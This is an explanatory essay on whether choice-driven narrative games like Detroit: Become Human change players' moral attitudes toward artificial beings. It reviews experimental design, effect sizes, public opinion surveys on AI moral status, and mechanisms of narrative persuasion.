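# Do Choice-Driven Narrative Games Change Players' Moral Attitudes Toward Artificial Beings?

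## The games, the question and how such effects are measured

In a choice-driven narrative game, the player's decisions change what characters do and how the plot goes. In some of these games, the player decides for an artificial being: a robot, an android (a robot with a human appearance), an AI program or a digital mind. Many people suppose that playing such games changes how players think real machines should be treated. If so, players should afterwards answer questions about machines differently from similar people who didn't play.

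### *Detroit: Become Human*

The studio Quantic Dream released *Detroit: Become Human* in 2018, and it had sold 15 million copies by January 2026. The story takes place in 2038, when cheap androids clean houses, look after children and work for the police. Some androids, known as deviants, have begun to feel and to disobey. The player controls three androids in turn. Kara is a housekeeper who runs away with a young girl. Markus cares for an elderly painter and ends up leading an android liberation movement. Connor is a police investigator whose job is to hunt deviants, so the player sometimes works against characters they control in other chapters.

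Nearly every scene branches. *'Detroit: Become Human' Forces You to Make Hard Choices* (Eadicicco, 2018) describes two scenes from a preview. In one, Connor has to talk to an android that has taken a girl hostage, and the player chooses whether he offers sympathy, a reassurance that may be false, or the blunt truth about what will happen. In the other, the painter asks Markus to make a picture of his own, and the player chooses the subject. Any of the three androids can die, and the plot then continues without that character, except that Connor is replaced by another unit of the same model. After each chapter, a flowchart reveals only the branches the player took, alongside figures for what other players chose (Lagrange, 2023, *Individualized Communal Experience*). Nikita Achanta needed over 100 hours to unlock all 85 endings (*Detroit Become Human was way ahead of its time*, Tom's Guide,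 2026).

An early chapter called "Stormy Night" shows how the choices work. Kara belongs to Todd, a violent man who lives with his daughter Alice. After a dinner that goes badly, Todd orders Kara not to move. If the player does nothing, Kara obeys. Avendano's *What Happens If You Don't Move As Kara in Detroit Become Human* recounts that the player then listens while Todd takes drugs, pulls off his belt and goes after the child, and that Alice is dead by the time Kara goes upstairs. If the player does move, an on-screen sequence shows Kara physically destroying her own programming, and she becomes a deviant. Alice also dies if Kara disobeys but then takes too long, according to Prima Games' *Detroit: Become Human* guide. If Kara gets to Alice's room in time, she fights Todd, and Gamepressure's *Detroit Become Human* walkthrough lists the outcomes. With Todd's pistol in hand, Kara kills him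 if she wins and Alice kills him if she loses. Without the pistol, Kara only stuns him. Kara and Alice then run for a bus.

The writers weighted this choice toward rebelling. Obeying leads to a child's death, and Avendano expected most players to disobey. Other choices in the game are just as lopsided. Much later, Kara learns that Alice is an android, and the player decides whether Kara stays close to her or becomes distant. Of the 261 fans who could tell Lagrange what they had done the first time, 253 had stayed close. So although the game has many branches, most players seem to take the sympathetic ones at the points that matter most for how they see androids.

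Other games have artificial characters. In *Nier: Automata* (2017), the player controls androids fighting a war against machines, though most of this action game is combat. *The Red Strings Club* (2018) is an adventure game about implants that alter people's minds, and one of its playable characters is an android.

### The claim and its five premises

How people should treat AI systems became a matter of company policy in 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in effect since 12 November, restricts abuse of its Claude models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the ban covers "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" in extreme cases, but not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or model testing. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects the thinking behind such measures. His *A warning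 about 'model welfare'* (2026) argued the month before the ban that AIs feel nothing, and that training them to believe they might have moral status could make them impossible to control. He has since called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). If a popular game changes what its players believe about machine suffering, it also changes which side of this dispute they start on.

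Players do report such changes. Achanta, a self-described AI skeptic, wrote in Tom's Guide that replaying *Detroit* had made her realize that sentient AI might arrive "sooner rather than later", and that the prospect of AI running humanlike bodies terrified her. This is weak evidence that the game changes moral attitudes, because she describes a change in her forecast and a feeling of fear, and doesn't say that anyone should treat today's AI systems differently. She also first played the game around 2018 and replayed it in 2026, and eight years of progress in AI could have changed her mind without the game.

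To get from anecdotes like this one to the general claim, five things have to be true:

1. Story games change attitudes at all, beyond entertaining people who already agree with them.
2. Choosing adds to the effect, so that playing does more than watching or reading the same story.
3. The effect reaches machines. A game that softens players' views of a human group might do nothing for their views of robots, since nobody doubts that the human group can suffer.
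4. It covers fear of AI as well as sympathy. Sympathy here means roughly seeing a machine as a moral patient, a being that people can wrong, and someone can hold that view while dreading what AI will do.
5. It lasts longer than the hour or so after the console goes off.

These premises matter in different ways. If story games change no attitudes, or only attitudes toward people, the claim is false. If choosing adds nothing, *Detroit* might still change minds, but a film with the same plot would work as well, and the claim should drop the word "choice-driven". If players' fear of AI doesn't change, they could finish the game wanting androids treated kindly and AI research stopped. An effect that fades within a week is a change in mood, with little bearing on what the public will accept. The full claim requires all five premises to be true, so it can't be more probable than the least probable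 of them.

### What makes an experiment informative

The most obvious method is to ask players. Lagrange recruited 430 people, mostly through *Detroit* fan forums, and analyzed the 268 who finished her questionnaire. They rated their immersion in the story at 6.49 on a scale from 0 to 7. They reported much less effect on their lives outside the game, averaging 2.57 when asked whether they now pictured a map of choices when making important decisions, though answers varied widely. Lagrange acknowledges that these results describe fans. They can't be used to determine whether the game changed players, because we don't know what the same people would have answered had they never played. Someone who already feels for fictional robots is more likely to buy the game, finish it and join a forum about it.

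Comparing players who chose kindly with players who chose harshly is no better, because attitudes shape choices. According to Lagrange's review of earlier work on the game, one team interviewed 19 players and found that they brought their everyday moral intuitions to the decisions in it. A link between kind choices and kind attitudes would therefore appear even if the game had no effect.

Random assignment avoids this problem. The researcher decides at random who plays, so any differences between the groups at the start, whether in age, fondness for science fiction or opinions about AI, are due to chance. These differences mostly cancel out with a few hundred people but may not with twenty, which is one reason to measure attitudes before the game as well as after.

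Suppose average support for robot rights rises from 4.0 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale among people who play the game, and from 4.0 to 4.3 in a comparison group. The comparison group rose by 0.3 without the game, perhaps because answering the same questions twice made people think about them, so the best estimate of the game's effect is the remaining 0.2. Researchers have to test whether the two changes differ from each other. A common mistake is to test each group separately, find a statistically significant rise in only one, and conclude that the game worked. Another problem is that people who answer questions about robots and then play an android for an hour will probably guess what the study is about, and some will give the answers they think the researchers want. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking the first set of questions a week earlier or by hiding them among others.

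What an experiment can establish then depends on what the other group does.

If players end up more sympathetic to artificial beings than people who played no game and had no other task, something about the session affected their answers. It could have been the story, the choices, a good mood after an hour's entertainment, or a wish to give the researcher the expected answer. This comparison is the easiest to get a positive result from, but it gives the least information about what caused the difference.

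The comparison group can play an unrelated game, such as a puzzle game, for the same hour. Both groups then experience the fun and fatigue of playing, so any remaining difference points to the game's content. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the choices from that of the plot, and players of the android game may still guess what the study is testing, since only they have spent an hour with androids. The android game will also seem more effective than it is if the other game, perhaps a brutal shooter, leaves people less sympathetic to everybody.

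The comparison group can get a passive version of the same story, by watching a recording or reading the script. Only this comparison can show whether choosing matters. It is also quite realistic for *Detroit*, since 36% of the fans in Lagrange's survey had watched someone else's playthrough online, and Eadicicco thought the game more exciting to watch than to play. But it can't show on its own whether the story has any effect. If players and viewers become more sympathetic by the same amount, the difference between them is zero, just as it would be if neither group had changed. A good study therefore adds a third group that isn't exposed to the story.

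Branching makes the passive version hard to build. If a player lets Alice die and the viewer sees her escape on the bus, any difference in their attitudes could come from having seen different stories. The usual remedy is a yoked design, in which each passive participant sees the path that one matched player chose, so that players and viewers as groups see the same set of deaths and rescues. But the player still gets a story that fits his or her own inclinations, while the viewer gets one that fits a stranger's. A viewer who would never have stood still in the kitchen may just be annoyed to watch someone else do it. So part of what looks like the effect of choosing may be the effect of getting the story one wanted.

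### Effect sizes and how many people a study needs

Studies use different questionnaires with different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. The effect size *d* is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{game}} - M_{\text{comparison}}}{SD}$$

Some papers report *g*, which is *d* with a small correction for small samples. If players average 4.6 on a seven-point scale of concern for robots, the comparison group averages 4.2, and the standard deviation is 1.6, then *d* = 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a *d* of 0.25 means that a randomly chosen player is more concerned than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 57% of the time, against 50% if the game had no effect. At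 a *d* of 0.8, the figure is about 71%. An effect of 0.25 is therefore too small to see in any one person, but it could still matter across millions of players.

Small effects need large studies. The power of a study is its chance of producing a statistically significant result when the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of people this takes in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

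The 16 comes from how much averages vary by chance. With *n* people per group, the difference between two group means has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. For that to happen four times out of five, the true difference, *d* standard deviations, must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 in total. Solving *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) for *n* gives 15.7/*d*², which rounds to 16/*d*².

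| True effect (*d*) | People per group | Total for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.24 | about 280 | about 560 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

Measuring attitudes before play also reduces the number of participants a study needs. If people's first answers correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the first answers cuts that number by about half.

A study that is too small will usually miss a real effect, and when it does detect one, it will tend to overestimate its size. If the true effect is 0.24, a study with 25 people per group has about a 13% chance of a significant result. With so few people, a difference has to reach about 0.57 to count as significant, so every study that finds a significant effect will report one more than twice as large as the real one. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published literature will look consistent and impressive.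 A large effect from a small experiment therefore deserves less trust than a modest effect from a big one.

The premise about choosing needs the largest sample to test. Suppose that playing an android game has an effect of 0.24 compared with no game, and that half of this comes from the story and half from making the decisions. The difference between players and yoked viewers would then be only 0.12, and detecting it reliably would take about 1,100 people in each group.

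## What a moral attitude toward an artificial being is

A player might finish *Detroit* thinking that androids can suffer, that they should have the vote, or that Kara would make a good babysitter. Many questionnaires would count all three opinions as a better attitude toward robots, though a player could hold the third and still see Kara as an appliance. To test whether the game changes moral attitudes, researchers need to know which opinion changed and which machines it is about.

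### Five attitudes that can come apart

Studies often conflate five attitudes. The table gives a sample questionnaire item for each. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) used the items on moral consideration and mind perception, and the pollster YouGov (2026) asked Americans a version of the legal rights item. The other two items are illustrations.

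| Attitude | The question behind it | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Moral consideration | May people harm it? | "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too." |
| Mind perception | Does it feel? | From 0 to 100, how capable are today's robots and AIs of having feelings? |
| Moral agency | Can it be guilty? | A delivery robot knocks a man over to save time. Does the robot deserve blame? |
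| Social acceptance | Would I live with one? | I would leave my child with an android for an evening. |
| Support for legal rights | Should the law protect it? | If AI systems become conscious, should they have any legal rights? |

Todd, the man who owns Kara, would score high on social acceptance and very low on moral consideration. He is happy to keep an android in the house with his daughter, but he doesn't care what happens to Kara. A player could finish the game with the opposite attitudes, pitying Kara but unwilling to leave a child with any machine that can destroy its own programming.

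Mind perception and moral consideration are different attitudes, though they usually go together. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a study of how people see different AIs, modeled the link between them and found that designs that make an AI seem to have more of a mind also affect how people judge it morally. But someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a chatbot feels anything may still think it wrong to torment one for fun, in case it does. People can also believe that a machine feels and care very little about it, as many do with the chickens they eat.

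Moral agency differs from both. A baby can be wronged but can't be guilty, while a person might think a military robot can be guilty but has no welfare of its own. A player may both blame and pity the android in *Detroit* that holds a girl hostage. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on real attitudes that also separate a machine's autonomy from its sentience. Pollsters seldom ask about machine guilt. YouGov didn't offer the AI itself as an option when it asked who should be legally responsible for libelous content made with AI; 49% of respondents picked both the company and the user, and 8% picked neither.

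Support for legal rights is typically lower than support for moral consideration. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the research organization Sentience Institute, asks Americans about AIs that can have good and bad experiences. In 2023, 71% agreed that such AIs would deserve respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for them (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). Someone can consistently favor respect without legal rights, just as most people think it wrong to be cruel to a dog but don't want dogs to own property.

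Pauketat and Anthis tested whether such attitudes are distinct in people's answers. They gave participants eight measures of moral consideration and used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers rise and fall together. The measures fell into three clusters. One was mind perception, and the other two were roughly whether AIs belong in one's circle of concern and whether one would do or support anything on their behalf. A single total can therefore hide opposing changes. If playing an android raises mind perception by a point and lowers social acceptance by a point, a study that adds the two will report no effect.

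### Caring about Kara and caring about chatbots

The claim about games concerns real machines, but the machines in the games are imaginary. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with two premises:

1. A machine that felt as Kara does would matter morally.
2. Today's AI systems feel as Kara does, or enough like it.
3. So today's AI systems matter morally.

The first line expresses a conditional attitude, and the third an attitude about actual machines. *Detroit* can strongly influence the first. A player who had never thought about machine suffering, or who assumed that it couldn't matter, spends hours with Kara, who is afraid and protects a child, and may conclude that being manufactured is no reason to discount her. But the game provides no evidence for the second line, because Kara has feelings only because the writers decided that she does. Similarly, a novel about trees that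 feel the axe might convince readers that cutting down such a tree would be cruel, but they would be mistaken to conclude from it that real foresters are cruel.

A player can therefore finish the game convinced that Kara deserves her freedom and still agree with Suleyman that existing AIs feel nothing.

The game also removes the hardest part of the real problem, finding out whether a machine is conscious. The player controls Kara and watches from the inside as her programming breaks, a view nobody has of a chatbot. When YouGov asked whether humans would be able to know if an AI became conscious, 31% of respondents thought so, 23% thought it impossible and 46% weren't sure.

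One could object that a change in the conditional attitude demands too little of players to count as moral change. Anyone who already believes that suffering is bad, whoever suffers, is committed to caring about a suffering android, so the game merely reminds them of something they would have accepted if asked. The change also doesn't require them to treat any existing machine differently.

The polls suggest the objection is wrong about many people. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll of 1,099 US citizens, 55% said AI systems should have no legal rights or protections even if they became conscious, 14% said they should, and 30% weren't sure. Some of the 55% may care about conscious machines and oppose only giving them legal protection. But others presumably think a machine's feelings wouldn't count, and a game that persuaded them otherwise would have changed a moral principle, which would matter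 a great deal if conscious machines were ever built.

By contrast, a player might start to worry about today's chatbots because Kara made machine feelings seem more likely. That player has changed a factual belief without evidence. This change may affect behavior more because chatbots are real, even though the game gives players the least reason to make it.

Many questionnaires also create a practical problem by asking about "AI" or "robots" without saying which ones. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. After an hour of *Detroit*, many more people would presumably think of androids. Suppose a woman rates her concern for chatbots at 2 out of 7 and her concern for humanlike androids at 5. If "AI" means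 a chatbot to her before the game and an android afterwards, her score rises by three points, although she hasn't changed her mind about either.

Researchers can avoid this by naming the machine and asking both kinds of question. Pauketat and Anthis did something similar when they asked separately about AIs that existed in 2021 and AIs that would exist in the future. Participants credited the future ones with more emotional capacity and valued their feelings more. If a game works by making people think harder about a principle, it should change answers about conscious androids and leave answers about current chatbots roughly unchanged. If concern for both rises equally, players may have confused the fiction with the facts, or they may be giving the answers they think the researchers want.

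### Which machines people think it wrong to harm

Market researchers use conjoint experiments to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. People choose between two products whose features vary at random. After thousands of choices, researchers can work out how much each feature adds to a product's appeal. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) applied this method to imaginary AIs.

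The study's 1,163 US participants each saw 13 pairs of "artificial beings" and chose which would be more morally wrong to harm. Each description listed seven features, drawn at random from 11. One being might express emotions to a great extent but not cooperate with humans at all, while the other cooperated but expressed no emotions. Because the features varied independently, beings that expressed emotions were on average like the others in every other respect, so the difference in how often participants chose them measures the effect of emotion expression alone.

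Each of the 11 features made people judge harming a being to be more wrong. Most of the figures below compare a being that had the feature "to a great extent" with one that didn't have it at all.

| Feature of the AI | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
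| Has a humanlike body (versus no body) | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Is highly intelligent (versus somewhat) | 8.4 |
| Exists for companionship (versus three other purposes) | 8.2 to 11.5 |

Participants picked one being from each pair, so the average being was picked 50% of the time. An effect of 22.1 points therefore means that they picked very expressive beings about 61% of the time and unexpressive ones about 39%. A robot-like body added 6.6 points over no body, less than half of what a humanlike body added.

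Apart from the body, the top five features all concern how the AI behaves toward others, and Ladak and colleagues group them as prosociality. They suggest people see AIs as a threat to their resources, identity and even survival, and so give an AI moral consideration only to the extent that it seems to mean well.

This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Emotion expression could matter because it makes a machine seem friendly or because it makes the machine seem able to suffer. Cooperation is better evidence for the first, prosocial explanation, since a machine can cooperate without feeling anything. It also had a larger effect than damage avoidance, a behavior that might suggest a capacity for pain. But *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* emphasizes the importance of perceived experience in moral judgments about AIs. Both probably matter, and the conjoint descriptions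 can't fully separate them.

Kara looks human, talks, shows fear and risks herself for a child, so she has nearly everything listed in the table. If the prosocial explanation is even partly right, any sympathy that players develop for androids in general may depend on having met a kind one, and a game about treacherous robots could have the opposite effect. In a choice-driven game, the player also helps decide how kind the android is. Players whose Kara breaks her programming to save Alice see a kinder android than those whose Kara stands in the kitchen and obeys.

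None of this requires the machine to feel anything. Ladak and colleagues wrote "expresses emotions" rather than "feels emotions" because some people think AIs can't have feelings. A chatbot that writes convincingly sad sentences would fit the description whether or not it is sad. So the features that prompt people's concern aren't reliable signs that the concern is warranted.

The format also forced participants to pick one being from each pair, even if they thought that harming either would be fine. The results therefore rank machines against each other, but don't measure how many people think that harming the top-ranked ones is wrong. Participants could also have understood "harm" in different ways, since kicking a robot and deleting a program are different acts. The researchers asked 20 more people what they had understood by the word, and most took it to include physical and psychological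 damage. Almost half said they had chosen beings that seemed more human.

### Who cares about machines, and the science-fiction link

Pauketat and Anthis compared people, rather than machines as the conjoint study did. They recruited 300 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analyzed the answers of the 283 who passed an attention check. Participants completed the measures of moral consideration and answered questions about their personality, politics, beliefs about technology and feelings toward AI. They could also donate part of a $2 bonus to organizations working to reduce nonhuman suffering.

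The strongest predictors were substratism, science-fiction fan identity, positive emotions toward AI, and techno-animism, the belief that technological objects have something like a spirit or life of their own.

Substratism means discounting a being because of what it is made of. A substratist would hold that a silicon mind with exactly Kara's feelings counts for less than a human one. Substratism was associated with lower moral consideration, as one would expect, but the result is less informative because the two measures overlap. One of the six substratism items is "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans," and anyone who agrees with this is bound to score low on moral consideration because it is almost the same question. The item also doesn't mention materials, so someone might agree with it because they think artificial beings feel nothing, which is a belief about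 minds rather than a prejudice against silicon. To isolate substratism, an item would have to specify that the machine feels as much as a human does.

The result on science fiction looks more relevant to games. People who identified more strongly as science-fiction fans gave AIs more moral consideration. Stories about robots may have made them care, but as with Lagrange's forum fans, people who already feel for robots may seek out stories about them. Another trait, such as curiosity about unfamiliar minds, could also lead to both the fandom and the moral consideration.

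Pauketat and Anthis measured some candidates for the third trait, including openness to experience and affinity for technology. But they added predictors to their statistical model in steps, and in their summary of the effects they report each predictor's coefficient from the step at which it first entered. Fan identity entered before openness and affinity for technology, so its coefficient in the summary isn't adjusted for them. Adjusting for them would help, but it couldn't rule out unmeasured traits or establish whether the concern or the fandom came first.

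The survey also measured fan identity rather than exposure to fiction. Its statements, such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan", are about belonging to a group. Someone who watches many robot films may not identify as a fan, and a fan may have no interest in androids. Even if the whole correlation were causal, it would reflect years of reading, watching and talking to other fans, and an evening with one game might have a much smaller effect.

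### What the American public thinks

The *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) provides the best baseline for public attitudes because it uses nationally representative samples and repeats its questions. It surveyed 3,500 people across one round in 2021 and two in 2023. Moral concern for AIs was higher in 2021 than the researchers had predicted, and it had risen further by 2023. The researchers note that ChatGPT was released between those rounds. Attitudes toward AIs can therefore shift noticeably in two years without the influence of a game.

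Support for banning the development of sentient AI also rose, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) describes a wave from late 2024 in which support reached 66%. People might support a ban out of moral concern, because a sentient AI could suffer, or out of fear of what it would do. The percentage alone can't distinguish these motives.

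In the same wave, 17% of respondents believed that sentient AIs already existed, 45% didn't and 38% weren't sure. In 2026, 7% of YouGov's respondents said that some AI systems had already developed consciousness. YouGov asked about consciousness rather than sentience, and offered a range of predictions about the future alongside the answer that it had already happened, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that belief in machine minds fell.

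The numbers on legal rights vary even more with the question. AIMS excludes people without an opinion from its percentages. Excluding them from the YouGov results too raises support for rights for conscious AI from 14% to about 20%, still far below the 38% that AIMS found in 2023. Some of the remaining gap may come from the answer options, since AIMS counts people who only "somewhat agree", while YouGov offered a plain yes or no. Opinion may also have become less favorable between the two surveys. In September 2025, Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* found 38% in favor of limited rights for some very advanced AIs and another 8% in favor of eventual rights similar to those of humans. But that poll covered just 353 people, all of whom had used AI for mental-health or emotional support, so it doesn't represent the general public. Sentience Institute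 ran another AIMS wave in 2025, but Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) mentions it without giving results.

These baselines affect what a game experiment can detect. If 71% of people already agree that sentient AIs deserve respect, a game can't persuade many more, although it could turn mild agreement into strong agreement. Support for legal rights is lower, so it has far more room to rise. A study could find no effect on the first question and a clear effect on the second, even if the game influenced its players in the same way.

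Survey results also depend on where the participants come from. In late 2024, the AIMS team gave the same survey to 1,099 people from its usual panels and 1,510 from Prolific, the site that supplied participants for both the conjoint study and the 2022 survey. In the Prolific group, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the usual sample. Yet the Prolific group showed less moral concern for AIs and saw them as less of a threat. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of the gap in concern. This gap probably affects the conjoint results less, because they depend on which of two machines a person would rather spare, not on how much that person cares about machines overall. An experiment that randomly assigned Prolific users to play a game or not would still correctly measure the game's effect on them, but people who start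 out more concerned about AI and more afraid of it might respond differently to the same story.

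## How choosing for a character could change a player's mind

Late in *Detroit*, Connor visits Elijah Kamski, the man who created the androids. Kamski offers to tell him what he knows about the deviants if Connor shoots an android. The player decides whether Connor pulls the trigger. Suppose a player refuses, and a week later minds more than before when people mistreat robots. Researchers have proposed several ways a game could cause this change. They differ on which players would change and by how much, and only some of them require the player to choose anything.

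### Ways a game could persuade

People who are absorbed in a story argue with it less. This is the idea behind transportation, the state in which a story takes up someone's attention, emotions and imagination. A player might object in a debate that a machine can act frightened without feeling fear, but not think of that objection while hoping that Kara and Alice catch their bus. If this is how games persuade, the most absorbed players should change their attitudes most, and an equally absorbing film should work equally well.

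The link between absorption and attitudes is well established but small. In *Effects of Narrative Transportation on Persuasion* (2012), van Laer, de Ruyter and Wetzels pooled 76 results from 9,446 participants and found an average correlation of 0.11. A person one standard deviation more absorbed than average would therefore typically be about a tenth of a standard deviation closer to the story's view. People who already agree with a story may also get absorbed in it more easily, which could explain part of the correlation. Van Laer and colleagues also found that people who already knew a story's topic were more absorbed. *Detroit* may therefore absorb science-fiction fans most, and in Pauketat and Anthis's survey, these fans already gave AIs more moral consideration.

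Identification involves taking on a character's goals and feelings. A player who controls Kara wants Alice to be safe, and so comes to see Todd, and any human who might report a runaway android, as an enemy. To change the player's view of machines, this sympathy has to extend from Kara to androids in general, which may not happen if the player identifies with her as a mother and hardly thinks of her as a machine. Perspective-taking, or imagining a situation from another being's position, is more deliberate, and a player can do it without sharing the character's aims. Choosing might help with both, because the player has to work out what Kara would want before picking an option, but readers identify with characters in novels without making any choices. On this account, playing as Kara should improve a player's attitude toward androids more than playing as Connor while he is still hunting them.

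The Proteus effect is players' tendency to behave as their avatar, the figure they control, would. A 2020 meta-analysis cited in Holl and Melzer's *Moral Minds in Gaming* (2022) found a small to medium effect. The effect concerns behavior and does not guarantee sympathy. A player who thinks of androids as cold and obedient might become colder and more obedient while controlling one. The effect should therefore depend more on the avatar's manner than on its suffering, and playing as Kara and playing as the early Connor could influence players in opposite directions.

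Felt responsibility depends most on choice. A viewer may be upset when Connor shoots the android, but only a player can feel guilty about it. Holl and Melzer (2021), in *To kill or not to kill*, cite earlier research in which unjustified virtual violence made empathetic players feel guilty. Guilt could change attitudes in either direction, though. One player who shoots the android might feel terrible and conclude that androids matter. Another might get rid of the same feeling by deciding that it was only a machine, which psychologists call moral disengagement. Players who spare the android may infer from their own mercy that they care about androids. Choosing could then make opinions more extreme in both directions without changing the average, and a study that compared only averages would miss the effect.

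Games might also persuade through their rules, which the game scholar Ian Bogost called procedural rhetoric in 2007. For example, a designer can show players that it's impossible to save on a low wage by giving them a low wage and a high rent and letting them try. In Todd's house, the rule is that an android who keeps obeying can't protect a child, and the player discovers it by acting. A player who goes through the chapter only once doesn't find out what the other choice would have led to. If games persuade this way, players who replay the chapter and try both options should change their attitudes more than those who play it once.

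De la Hera, Jansz and colleagues (2021), in *Persuasive Gaming in Context*, describe the dispute that followed. Miguel Sicart objected in 2011 that players make their own decisions and create a personal experience, so a designer can't count on the rules to deliver a message. Bogost had predicted that games would become a primary tool for persuasion, but later acknowledged that not everything had gone as he expected. De la Hera and colleagues take a middle position, that games persuade through rules together with story, images and sound. This fits *Detroit* better than an explanation based on rules alone, since the lesson about obedience comes with a child's death, and either could be what moves the player.

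### What could get in the way

Kara's fight with Todd uses quick-time events, on-screen prompts that the player must answer by pressing the right button before time runs out. A player watching for the next prompt has less attention left for Kara's fear. After a mistake, players may be angrier at themselves for reacting slowly than at Todd. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning players to the game's difficulty settings. If the controls distract from the story, players on the easier setting should change their attitudes more.

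Players can also treat characters as pieces in a game. When players explained their decisions in *Detroit* in interviews for *But They're My Avatar* (2020), the two themes that emerged were the avatar's emotions, or lack of them, and strategy. A player with a strategy may protect Kara the way a chess player protects a queen. Some features of *Detroit* encourage this approach. A new unit replaces Connor when he dies. Bubnowska (2025) notes in *How decisive are you while playing a video game?* that the trophy system rewards both the most peaceful and the most violent outcomes, so players who want every trophy will have to be cruel at some point, whatever they think of androids.

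Science in Public's *How good or evil are you when gaming?* summarizes a study of a game with a morality meter, which gives players moral feedback on their actions. Players used the meter more as a moral guide than as a score, although their attitudes toward it varied during play. They can evidently think both strategically and morally in one session.

A more serious problem is that people resist when they notice someone trying to change their minds. *A psychologically "embedded" approach to designing games for prosocial causes* (Kaufman and Flanagan, 2015) reviews research on this reaction, which occurs even when people agree with the message. *Detroit* makes its message obvious. Its androids have to stand in a separate compartment on the bus, and Chloe, the android who hosts the main menu, tells new players that "this is not just a story. This is our future." A player who is sure that AIs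 feel nothing may feel lectured and refuse to reconsider.

Kaufman and Flanagan recommend hiding the message, an approach they call embedded design. They tried it with *Awkward Moment*, a party game in which players draw cards describing embarrassing situations and compete to offer the best reaction. In one experiment, 309 pupils aged 12 to 14 played in small groups. Some groups got a deck that mixed five situations involving bias against girls with seven ordinary embarrassments. The pupils were also asked to assign six jobs to pictures of three women and three men. Among those who had played with the bias cards, 58% made one of the women the scientist, compared with 18% of those who had played a version without them and 25% of those who answered before playing.

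This suggests that a game can change players' answers without an overt message, at least for a few minutes. It doesn't show that hiding the message helps, so the researchers tested that in a second experiment with 232 pupils. Some played a game in which five of the 12 cards involved bias, some played a version with nine such cards, and the rest played an unrelated card game. All of them then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. Drawing it so that other people can read it is supposed to indicate perspective-taking, and 89% of pupils did so after the game with five bias cards, 63% after the one with nine, and 29% after the unrelated game.

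Kaufman and Flanagan conclude that less is more, but the statistics are weaker than those percentages suggest. They sensibly analyzed the 48 playgroups rather than the individual pupils, since pupils who play together influence each other. They report a chi-square value of 5.38 and a *p*-value below 0.05, but with three conditions that chi-square value corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.07, which misses the usual 5% threshold. The test also compares all three conditions at once, and the biggest gap is between the five-card version and the unrelated game. In a pilot study with 20 playgroups, introducing the game as one about "awkward social stereotypes" rather than "awkward social situations" lowered the share who chose a female scientist from 57% to 30%, but the difference wasn't significant at the 5% level either.

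A designer could reasonably choose to hide the message. But even the nine-card version did much better than the unrelated game, so an obvious message may be less effective without backfiring. These were also card games about prejudice between people, with no plot or character to get attached to.

*Detroit* uses another technique that Kaufman and Flanagan describe, the delayed reveal, in which the audience learns that a character belongs to an outside group only after growing attached to that character. Players look after Alice for most of the game before they find out that she is an android. By then, someone who would not have cared about an android child has spent hours protecting one. Nearly all the fans in Lagrange's survey still felt close to her after the reveal.

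The game's message may also be about people rather than robots. Bubnowska quotes the lead designer, David Cage, as saying that the studio wanted to talk about segregation, discrimination and domestic violence. A player who takes the androids as stand-ins for oppressed people could finish the game more concerned about racism but not about robots.

Finally, the choices may matter less than they seem to. Bubnowska argues that they are largely an illusion, because the designers decide where players can act and which actions to reward. In the opening scene, the game rewards players with a short scene if they have Connor save a fish. The game also includes cruel humans besides Todd, such as Zlatko, who kidnaps and tortures androids. Players can choose whether the android revolution is peaceful or violent, but not whether androids have feelings.

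This criticism weakens the guilt-based account only if players notice the steering. A player who believes that standing still killed Alice can feel guilty even though the writers rigged the scene. Replaying the scene makes the steering easier to notice, because a player who tries two answers and gets the same result learns that the choice made no difference. Replaying could therefore weaken players' sense of responsibility, even though it should strengthen persuasion through rules. Transportation and identification don't require free choice, and steering may even help them by keeping the player on the androids' side. Steering is a bigger problem for researchers who want to use players' choices as evidence of what players think.

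### Players may bring their morals with them

The main alternative to all these mechanisms is that people who are already kind make kind choices in the game. In that case, the game lets players express their existing morals without changing them.

The 19 interviews mentioned in Lagrange's review offer some support for this. Arrambide and colleagues, who conducted them, also gave the players a questionnaire about moral values. According to the University of Waterloo's *Real-Life Morals in Gaming* (2022), the players' decisions were affected by their connection with the characters as well as their everyday morals. But the interviews contain only the players' own accounts of why they acted, and people tend to remember their reasons as more consistent than they were.

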